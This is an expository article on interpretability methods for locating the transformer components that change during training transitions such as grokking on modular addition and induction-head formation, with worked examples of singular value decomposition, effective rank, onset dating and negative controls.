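# Locating the parts of a small transformer that reorganize during a training transition, using singular value decomposition, neuron activations and circuit tracing

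## Transitions in training and the parts of a small transformer

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a measure of how poorly the network predicts its training examples. Behaviour usually improves about as gradually as the weights change, but sometimes a network stays near chance on a task for thousands of steps and then masters it within a short stretch of training. This is an example of a transition, a period of training when behaviour or internal structure changes much faster than before and after.

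A researcher has two checkpoints, copies of a network's weights saved at two training steps. The earlier copy fails at the task and the later one succeeds, and the researcher wants to know which internal parts changed along with the behaviour. Subtracting one set of weights from the other helps little, because training moves nearly every weight at nearly every step, whether or not the weight is related to the new ability. Even the one-layer network described below has roughly 220,000 weights, and its training includes weight decay, which shrinks all of them slightly at each step. The researcher therefore has to describe each checkpoint in larger units (matrices, neurons, attention heads and the connections between them) and compare the descriptions.

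This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's weights and internal values to find out what the network computes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field with AI safety in mind and treat attributing transitions to components as a separate topic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had already raised the safety motive in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, pointing out that if abilities can form abruptly, undesired or dangerous behaviour could too. Most of the detailed evidence, however, comes from one- or two-layer models trained on artificial tasks.

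### The parts of a one-layer transformer

A transformer is the type of network used in current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or other symbols) and scores each token that might come next. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 97, where counting restarts from 0 at 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The input is always three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Their design follows *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), which used a modulus of 113. The notation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

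The calculation starts with the embedding matrix, W_E. It has one column of 128 numbers for each token, and the network looks up a token by taking its column. It then adds a positional vector, another 128 numbers that depend only on whether the token stands first, second or third:

x_i = W_E t_i + p_i

Here t_i is the token at position i, written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and p_i is the positional vector. The result, x_i, is the start of the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps at each position. Each later part multiplies this vector by a matrix, calculates something from the product and adds the result back in. The residual stream at any point is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier parts have added. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, since the layers affect one another only through it. They also note that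 its 128 coordinates have no individual meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the outputs the same.

Attention heads move information between positions. The example network has four, and each head has four matrices that work in pairs. The query-key pair, W_Q and W_K, determines where the head takes information from. At the equals sign the head calculates a query, and at every position it calculates a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

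s_i = (W_K x_i) · (W_Q x_eq)

A_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all positions j)

If a has a score of 2, b has a score of 0 and the equals sign has a very low one, the attention weights are about 0.88 for a and 0.12 for b. The output-value pair, W_V and W_O, determines what the head moves from those positions:

head output = W_O W_V (A_a x_a + A_b x_b + A_eq x_eq)

The outputs of the four heads add up in the residual stream. No head depends on another head in the same layer, so a researcher can delete one without changing the others.

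The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block follows the attention heads and has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of its row of the matrix W_in with the residual stream, then applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The network multiplies the neuron's column of the matrix W_out by this output and adds the result to the residual stream. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, rotating the space of neurons would change what the network does. This makes a single neuron a natural unit of study, unlike a single coordinate of the residual stream.

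The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into one score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the one with the largest logit. The gap between the logit of the correct answer and the largest logit of a wrong answer is the margin. Writing y for the residual stream at the equals sign after the attention heads, the last two stages are

logits = W_U ( y + W_out ReLU(W_in y) )

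The table gives the sizes for addition modulo 97, leaving out the column of W_E for the equals sign.

| Matrix | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | 128 × 97 | turns each number into a vector |
| W_Q, W_K | 32 × 128 per head | set the attention weights |
| W_V, W_O | 32 × 128 and 128 × 32 per head | set what a head moves |
| W_in | 512 × 128 | gives each neuron its input |
| W_out | 128 × 512 | adds neuron outputs to the residual stream |
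| W_U | 97 × 128 | turns the final vector into logits |

Nanda and colleagues tested how much each of these routes matters after training by ablation, which means removing a part's contribution, or replacing it with an average, and measuring the effect on performance. Removing the attention from the equals sign to itself had no effect, and removing the route by which the residual stream bypasses the neurons left accuracy unchanged. Removing the attention heads raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 24.3, far above the roughly 4.7 that uniform guessing among 113 answers would give. In their model, then, almost everything that decides the answer passes through the heads and then the neurons, and the logits are close to W_U W_out times the neuron outputs. They treat W_U W_out as a single matrix, W_L, because the network uses the two only in combination.

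### Grokking

Grokking is a standard example of a transition: a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has memorized the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using two-layer transformers. They wrote out tables for operations such as division modulo 97, trained a network on half of the entries and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network got nearly all its training entries right in under 1,000 steps. On the test entries, it showed very little sign of generalizing for 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to match its training accuracy. Power and colleagues chose the settings for this run to show how late generalization can begin. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together.

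The delay is shorter in the running example but still clear. Mehendale and Chopra trained on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs, about 2,800 sums, and repeated the run with 30 random seeds, which fix the initial weights and other random choices. Every run memorized its training sums within 250 steps. They define the onset of grokking as the first step with test accuracy of at least 95%. In 29 runs, the onset came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The other run did not reach 95% within its 25,000 steps.

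So a network can have a perfect score on the training sums at both step 1,000 and step 22,000, but fail on nearly all other sums at step 1,000 and get them right at step 22,000. A method that works for unseen pairs requires a relation between one number and the next, which memorizing sums does not. Researchers know this relation in detail for modular addition.

### How a grokked network adds

Numbers modulo P can be arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πn/P. Adding b means turning by the angle of b, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as P leads back to 0. Power and colleagues had already seen a trace of this in some networks trained on modular addition, where the output weights lay in a ring when they joined each number to the number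 8 larger. Nanda and colleagues then worked out a grokked network's whole method from its weights.

Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/P. The embedding represents a by the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and neurons combine them according to the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

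These two values are the point on the circle that belongs to the sum, and the wrap-around at P has happened by itself. To score a possible answer c, the network compares that point with the point for c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that W_L can hold as weights, so the last step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. When P is prime, the score is 1 if c is the correct answer and less than 1 for every other c.

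The method is easy to follow with P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the correct answer is 1. With k = 1 the angle for one step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding gives

cos(3w) = −0.901, sin(3w) = 0.434, cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975.

The identities then give

cos(8w) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623 (to rounding)

sin(8w) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782

which is the point for the number 1, at 51.4 degrees. The next table scores all seven answers with k = 1, does the same with k = 2, and adds the two.

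| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours on the circle. With two, the margin rises to 1.60, because answers that score close to the correct one at one frequency score much lower at the other. This effect matters more as the modulus grows. For P = 113 and k = 14, Nanda and colleagues calculate that an answer 8 away from the correct one still scores 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two frequencies is far below that of the correct answer. The network they analysed most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

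One step needs more explanation. The identities contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), and a weight matrix can only multiply its inputs by constants and add them. An attention head can produce a product, because its attention weights depend on the input too. Suppose a head gives a the weight 0.5 + d and b the weight 0.5 − d, and moves cos(wa) or cos(wb) from the respective position. Its output is then

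0.5 (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + d (cos(wa) − cos(wb))

Nanda and colleagues found that d is close to a constant times cos(wa) − cos(wb), plus a similar term in sines. The last part of the output therefore contains (cos(wa) − cos(wb)) squared, which expands to −2 cos(wa) cos(wb) plus terms that depend on a or b alone. Two of the four heads in their model work roughly this way, and the other two mainly enlarge the embedding. The neurons also supply products, since ReLU is not linear. Mehendale and Chopra show this in a second, simpler network whose neurons square their input, so that an input of cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives the product directly.

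The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong, at least for this one task. Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)). The replacement accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and the test loss fell. They also found that W_L consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the part of the neuron outputs along those ten directions halved the loss, while removing that part raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. The extra structure in the network was apparently noise left over from memorization. By their measures, the useful structure had been building up well before test accuracy rose.

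The frequencies vary between training runs. Four other seeds settled on three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, so two grokked networks compared weight by weight would show little agreement even though both use the same method. The method also depends on the task. *Progress measures* dealt with modular addition, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other group operations, warns that Fourier transforms (the decomposition into sines and cosines) are specific to modular addition. A researcher who faces an unfamiliar task does not know in advance which structure to look for. Modular addition is useful mainly because the method the network learns is already known, so researchers can check whether a general technique finds the right parts.

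### Induction heads

The other standard example concerns copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. At the second B in the sequence A B C A B, it would copy C, because C followed the first B. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of that token. The tokens are random so that the network cannot have memorized the sequence.

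In the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Copied from the previous position | none | A | B | C | A |

The induction head sits in the second layer. At position 5, its query corresponds to the current token, B, and its keys correspond to the bottom row. Only the key at position 3 matches, so the head puts most of its attention there, and its output-value pair copies the token at that position, C, into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot do this, since its keys depend only on the token at their own position. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token. One-layer models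 then developed the improvement they otherwise lack.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning, the improvement in predictions as more of the text becomes available. In models with more than one layer, it also rose abruptly, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of the loss), between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve has a visible bump there. Removing the induction heads from small models without neurons removes almost all of their in-context learning, so the link is causal in those models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they concede that some other mechanism might have formed at the same time.

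Later work reproduced the transition in more controlled settings. In the small transformer of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss fell suddenly to near zero as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the task and the architecture enough to prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weight settings. In their experiments, only 3 of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the head. Induction heads remain a test case for new methods, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters.

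Grokking and the formation of induction heads are useful to compare because they change different parts of a transformer. Grokking changes the embedding, neurons and output weights, whereas an induction head depends on a connection between two layers. Both transitions produce a circuit, a set of parts and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, but no single measurement shows both circuits equally well.

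### What it means for a part to reorganize

A part of a network can change in strength, direction, role or connection. A 2×2 matrix can show the difference between strength and direction. Suppose it doubles the first coordinate of its input, outputs the result as its first coordinate and discards the second input coordinate. If training makes it multiply by 4 instead, its strength has changed. If training makes it double the second input coordinate and discard the first, its strength is the same, but it responds to a different direction. Larger matrices have many such directions, and singular value decomposition is the standard way to separate them. It splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength.

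Because the residual stream can be rotated freely, a change in one matrix's directions matters only if it changes how they lie relative to those of the next matrix. If the directions along which W_E writes and the directions to which W_in responds rotate together, the neurons get the same input and the computation is unchanged. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measures changes in both strength and direction. In a transformer that grokked modular addition, the weight matrices came to rely on fewer directions at about the time of grokking, and the directions of successive matrices aligned, beginning early in training with the strongest ones. An image classifier showed a similar drop in the number of directions, but alignment did not spread in the same way. The grokking result comes from a single seed, so it illustrates that strength and direction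 can change separately but cannot establish how often they do.

The role of a neuron or head is what it responds to. In a grokked network, most neurons follow one frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in output for each of 433 of their 512 neurons. A neuron that first reacts to a scattered set of memorized pairs and later rises and falls regularly with a and b has changed its role, and this change might not show up in the overall size of its weights.

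A connection changes when one part starts or stops depending on another. The induction head is the clearest case, since it works only if its keys pick up what an earlier head writes. Connections can also fall out of use. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training. By the end, removing that direct path lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although the second layer still relied on those heads' output.

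Singular value decomposition detects changes in strength and direction, neuron activations show changes in the roles of neurons, and circuit tracing detects changes in the connections between parts and in the roles of attention heads.

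## Dating the transition and choosing checkpoints, seeds and controls

To compare a network before and after a transition, a researcher should date the transition by the network's behaviour. If the researcher instead dates it by a change in some weight matrix, the finding that this matrix changed during the transition follows from the choice of date.

### Loss curves and the in-context learning score

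The loss curve is the simplest place to look for a transition. A transition that affects enough of the network's predictions leaves a bump in the curve, which is easiest to find as a local peak in the slope. Barez and colleagues consider this the crudest method, since most transitions affect too few predictions to show up. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that no transition occurred.

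A metric aimed at one capability is more sensitive than overall loss. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with a score, the model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. A general improvement lowers both losses, so it largely cancels out. If the losses are 2.85 nats at token 500 and 3.0 at token 50, the score is −0.15. If further training lowers both by 0.5, the score stays at −0.15, but if only the loss at token 500 falls, to 2.6, the score becomes −0.4. Olsson and colleagues saw a change of about this size when induction heads formed. To use such a score, the researcher must already know which capability to look for. The score also does not identify the mechanism, because any better use of earlier text would lower it.

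### Defining the onset

Researchers usually date grokking to the first logged step at which test accuracy crosses a threshold. Mehendale and Chopra set the threshold at 95%, while Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, used 90% and checked how much the choice matters. Judging by Truong's figures for a small network trained on modular addition, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% moves the median onset from about step 17,500 to about step 21,500.

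A high threshold also dates the end of the rise more than its beginning. In the simpler network that Mehendale and Chopra trained, average test accuracy was already 37% at step 10,000, but the onset came at step 12,633 on average. To date the beginning, a researcher can look for the point where a measure f accelerates most. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, take the step t that maximizes

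[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed interval. The table applies this to invented accuracies with Δ = 100.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60 | 95 | 99 |
| Value of the formula | | 1 | 6 | 43 | −15 | −31 | |

The formula puts the start at step 300, and the 95% threshold puts the onset at step 500. Either date is reasonable if the researcher chooses it before looking at the weights and reports which one was used. The formula as written works for a measure that rises. For a loss, the researcher has to reverse the sign, or the formula picks the step where the drop levels off.

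### Transitions that no chosen metric covers

Every method so far needs a measure chosen in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues start from individual examples instead. A loss curve averages over thousands of examples, so it can be smooth even when different groups of examples improve abruptly at different times. A single example can also depend on several skills that the network learns at different times. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore splits the loss by example and by the direction in which the weights move.

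1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in the space of all weights along which the loss curves most sharply, among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Discard directions along which the average loss rises over the whole of training.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much the example's loss changed because the weights moved that way between two checkpoints. If the weights moved a distance m, the example's loss has slope g along the direction, and c is its curvature, the change is about g·m + ½·c·m². With g = −0.5, m = 0.1 and c = 2, it is −0.05 + 0.01 = −0.04.
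3. Add up these changes over training, which gives one curve per example and direction.
4. For each direction separately, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes, and see what the examples in a group have in common.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions of the answer, but not the sums in which the network has to carry a 1. Sums with a carry made up at most 51% of any group from ordinary loss curves, but 97% of the purest POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already flattened, while none of the groups from ordinary loss curves did. However, the 97% describes only the best group, and POLCA has more chances to produce a pure group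 because it forms new groups for every direction.

They also applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label. One such group contained places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result, because they did not know the skills beforehand and chose the final labels by hand.

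POLCA requires a lot of compute. In the arithmetic experiment, it needed the loss changes of 5,000 output tokens every 20 training steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would require fewer checkpoints, which would weaken the signal. A direction in weight space can also involve every matrix at once, so it may not identify which parts of the model changed. POLCA is therefore most useful for finding when something changed and which examples it affected. Those examples can then be used as test inputs for methods that examine individual parts.

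### Jumps produced by the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the model. They compared models of different sizes, but the argument also applies to training steps. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, the score appears to jump even when the chance of getting each token right improves steadily.

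| Chance per token | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported sharp changes, but reply that such changes also occur in continuous metrics, in the losses of single examples and in internal representations, all within single training runs. The choice of metric does not account for either of the standard transitions, since both appear in continuous metrics. In grokking, the test loss drops sharply as accuracy rises, and the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses. Barez and colleagues still regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

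Accuracy can also mislead by levelling off while the network is still changing. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, the median margin rose from 0.105 at step 12,500, close to the onset, to 0.470 at step 20,000, although test accuracy was at or near 100% for most of that time. Recording the loss or the margin alongside accuracy at every checkpoint avoids both problems.

Physicists use "phase transition" in a stricter sense, which a steep curve from one network does not meet. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a transition in this sense by measuring how strongly trained networks' internal representations concentrate in a few directions, across 13 prime moduli and ten sizes of training set. The change from spread-out to concentrated representations became sharper as the modulus grew, and it centred on a training set of roughly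 40% of all pairs. The data fitted a true transition better than one simple model of a gradual change, but did not establish which type of transition it was. The result describes how the finished network depends on the amount of training data, not when a change happens within a run. The looser sense of "transition" does not depend on it.

### A transition read from generated words

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025), Hong and Hong dated a transition using only the model's output. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters, using five seeds and 600 epochs. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split the text into words and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

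The average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong also cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each window, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a fixed average rate. It fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to about 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong place the transition at epochs 230 to 250. They report that the training and validation losses stay smooth throughout, although none of their 15 figures plots the loss.

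The evidence from the windows is weaker than it looks. Each window contains 21 words. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). The variance-to-mean ratio is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. At q = 0.1 the two ratios are 0.9 and 0.1, and at q = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.8. The swap that Hong and Hong interpret as a change from random to regular word use would therefore occur even if the share of correct words rose gradually and the words stayed independent. A binomial distribution would have been a better baseline than the Poisson because it accounts for the fixed window size. However, a gradual rise in q would not produce the narrow peak that Hong and Hong report at epochs 230 to 250 in the distance between the counts and the Poisson distribution.

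The date is also less precise than a 20-epoch window implies. The number of different correct words grows fastest between epochs 250 and 400, and Hong and Hong's description of the most frequent words puts the model in the middle of the transition at epoch 350. Checkpoints saved only around epoch 240 could miss much of the change.

Word statistics also don't show what changed inside the model. The same rise in word length could come from attention heads that begin to attend further back, from neurons that begin to respond to common letter sequences, or from many small changes across all eight layers. Hong and Hong acknowledge that the connection between their statistics and the model's internal structure is unknown. They propose singular value decomposition of the model's representations, analysis of neuron activations and circuit tracing as future work to identify which structures reorganize.

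In their account of earlier research, they credit a study of grokking to Agarwal, Morcos and Krishnamurthy, but the title and preprint number in their reference list belong to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues. Other papers could repeat this error.

### Checkpoint spacing and alignment

Checkpoints have to be closer together than the events they are meant to separate. Mehendale and Chopra repeated each transformer run with a checkpoint every 250 steps and found that the number of directions used by W_in, the matrix that feeds the neurons, dropped most steeply about 900 steps after the onset. At this spacing, each event is recorded up to 250 steps late, so the 900-step gap could be wrong by up to 250 steps either way, which is not enough to reverse the order. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, both events would usually fall between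 the same two checkpoints, so their order would be unknown.

Training the model twice reduces the storage needed for checkpoints. The first run logs only measures that take little compute, such as loss and accuracy, to date the transition. The second run uses the same seed and saves the weights often around that date. The saving hardly matters for a one-layer transformer with 220,000 weights, since 100 checkpoints take up less than 100 megabytes. For the 40-million-weight Wikipedia model, 100 checkpoints would take about 16 gigabytes. There is no settled rule for how many checkpoints are enough. Truong leaves the question to future work and suggests thinning out the checkpoints of a finished run until the estimated dates become unreliable.

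Runs with different seeds also have to be aligned before averaging. At step 12,000 some of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers had grokked and others had not, so an average over all of them describes a half-generalized network that may not exist in any single run. The average curve would also rise slowly even if every individual curve rose steeply. Subtracting each run's onset from its step count aligns the runs by placing the onset at step 0 in each one.

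Memorization came early in all of these runs, but the onset varied, so an internal change that comes shortly after the onset in every run cannot be an effect of memorization with a fixed delay. Subtracting the onset from each step assumes that events around the onset unfold at the same speed in early and late runs. If a later change takes longer in runs that grok late, dividing each step by the onset aligns the runs better.

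### Seeds and negative controls

Researchers can define a measure in many ways, and with only a few runs it is easy to choose the definition that gives the neatest result. Mehendale and Chopra defined their timing measure on seeds 0 to 14 before training seeds 15 to 29. They then applied the same measure to the new runs, and the timing held. Truong withdrew a claim made without such a check. In an early analysis with four or five training settings per task, the time at which the embedding finished compressing seemed to follow the setting, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.95 on the two tasks. With seven and nine settings, the correlations fell to 0.18 and 0.29.

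Variation across seeds reflects only what the seed changes. Bi and colleagues ran 50 seeds for each condition, but all 50 used the same split of the data into training and test examples. Their spread therefore reflects the initial weights and the course of training, but not the effect of which examples the network saw. Failed runs also need to be reported, because averages over the successful runs alone describe the faster part of the group. In Truong's transformer experiments, only 16 of 21 runs in one set and 14 of 18 in another reached 90% test accuracy, and runs with the same setting took anywhere from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 steps.

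A negative control is a run that trains similarly but never makes the transition. Any signal that is equally strong in the control is not specific to the transition. Mehendale and Chopra used three kinds of negative control.

| Negative control | Same as the main runs | Different from the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler network, five runs with randomly shuffled labels | architecture and optimizer | the labels follow no rule |
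| Transformer, three seeds each with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 1.0 | task, data and architecture | the weights shrink more slowly |
| Transformer, the one seed of 30 that did not grok | all settings | possibly only slower than the others |

Each control has a different weakness. Nanda and colleagues found that grokking did not occur without regularization, so lowering weight decay reliably prevents it. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that large amounts of weight decay also push matrices towards fewer directions. A difference between a normal run and one with little weight decay could therefore come from the weight decay itself rather than from generalization. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) relies on controls without any weight decay, so its comparisons of singular values have this problem.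 Shuffled labels keep the weight decay but replace the task with pure memorization. The failed seed is the closest match to the successful runs, but there is only one, and it might have grokked if training had continued past step 25,000. A signal that separates the successful runs from all three kinds of control is much more convincing than one that separates them from only one.

Controls can also rule out a promising signal. In Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network, one measure of how regularly neurons respond to their inputs rises before the onset, but it also rises in every network that never groks.

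### Values measured at the onset

Truong's July 2026 audit tests whether a checkpoint saved at the transition's onset can be described as the network that generalizes. It examines the embedding's effective rank, roughly the number of directions the matrix uses. The main experiments trained a network with a single layer of 256 neurons on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong held the overall size of the weights at one of several fixed levels so that runs would grok at different speeds. Each level had six seeds, and training continued for 200,000 steps.

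Truong counted compression as finished at the first step after the onset where the effective rank had completed 90% of its fall from the onset value to its final level. For example, if the rank is 50 at the onset and settles at 7, compression finishes when the rank reaches 11.3.

The rank at the onset was typically three to five times its final value. In the addition runs that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. Compression finished a median of 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the network had taken to grok. Looser and stricter versions of the 90% rule give delays ranging from about 10,500 to 25,500 steps.

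The onset value also did not reflect a difference between runs. At the smallest weight size for addition, the network generalized only partially, with test accuracy near 99%, and its embedding hardly compressed. At the next size up, the network generalized fully and its embedding compressed strongly.

| Weight size (1.00 = size reached at grokking in normal training) | Effective rank at onset | Final effective rank |
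|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| 1.05 | 48 | 12 |

A researcher with only the onset checkpoints would have concluded that the two networks were nearly the same.

The effect is smaller in transformers. In a one-layer transformer, the embedding's effective rank at the onset was typically 1.3 times its final value, and compression finished about 27,000 steps after the onset. In a separate comparison with few seeds, a transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the onset, compared with 25% for the same transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream.

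These figures help to settle an apparent disagreement. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the drop in validation loss coincides precisely with the onset of low-rank behaviour, and Truong presents the audit as a correction to that view. Mehendale and Chopra put the steepest fall about 900 steps after the onset. The three results concern different matrices and date different events: the beginning of compression, its fastest point and its end. A claim that compression "coincides with" or "follows" grokking therefore needs to specify the event and the matrix.

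Truong does not identify any published study that reached a wrong conclusion by measuring at the onset, so the audit documents only a risk. It is still worth saving checkpoints well beyond the onset and checking that each measure has stopped changing. A run of 25,000 steps may be too short, since a network that groks at step 21,000 has only 4,000 steps left. A measure can also level off temporarily. In one of Truong's settings with low weight decay, the effective rank held at about 22 for a while after grokking, then fell to about 4 as the overall size of the weights roughly doubled.

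## Singular values and the number of directions a weight matrix uses

Effective rank, the quantity in Truong's audit, summarizes a matrix's singular values, which measure how many directions the matrix uses and how strongly it uses each one. A researcher can compute them from the weights alone, without knowing what the network has learned, so they are a natural place to start when comparing checkpoints. But they are easy to misread, because the number of directions can fall even when the network's computation has not narrowed.

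### A matrix as a set of channels

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as a product of three matrices:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions of length 1. Σ has the singular values on its diagonal, from largest to smallest, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out the product gives a sum:

W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

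Each term is a separate channel that takes the part of the input along v, multiplies it by σ and sends the result out along u. Because the input directions are perpendicular, the amount that goes through one channel does not affect the others. A matrix has at most as many channels as its smaller dimension, so W_in, which is 512 × 128, has at most 128.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has two channels.

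| Channel | Singular value | Input direction | Output direction | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) | (1.5, 4.5) |
| 2 | 2.24 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.95, −0.32) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The two outputs add up to (3, 4), which is the full matrix's output for the input (1, 0). Keeping only channel 1 would give (1.5, 4.5). Keeping only the k strongest channels is called truncation, and it produces the closest matrix to the original that has only k channels.

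Rotating the residual stream doesn't change a weight matrix's singular values, so the weights from two seeds can look unrelated and still have matching singular values. Rotating the space of neurons doesn't change the singular values either, but it does change what the network computes. Two versions of W_in can therefore have identical singular values and very different neurons.

### Effective rank and stable rank

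Effective rank measures how evenly the singular values share the total. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then calculate

effective rank = exp( −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) )

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. Stable rank compares the sum of the squared singular values with the largest square:

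stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

For singular values of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the entropy is 0.868 and the effective rank is about 2.38. The stable rank is 18/16, or 1.125. A third measure is the smallest number of directions that together carry at least 99% of the sum of squares.

| Singular values | Effective rank | Stable rank | Directions for 99% of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
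| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 2.38 | 1.125 | 3 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 1.89 | 1.03 | 3 |
| 4, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.89 | 1.03 | 3 |

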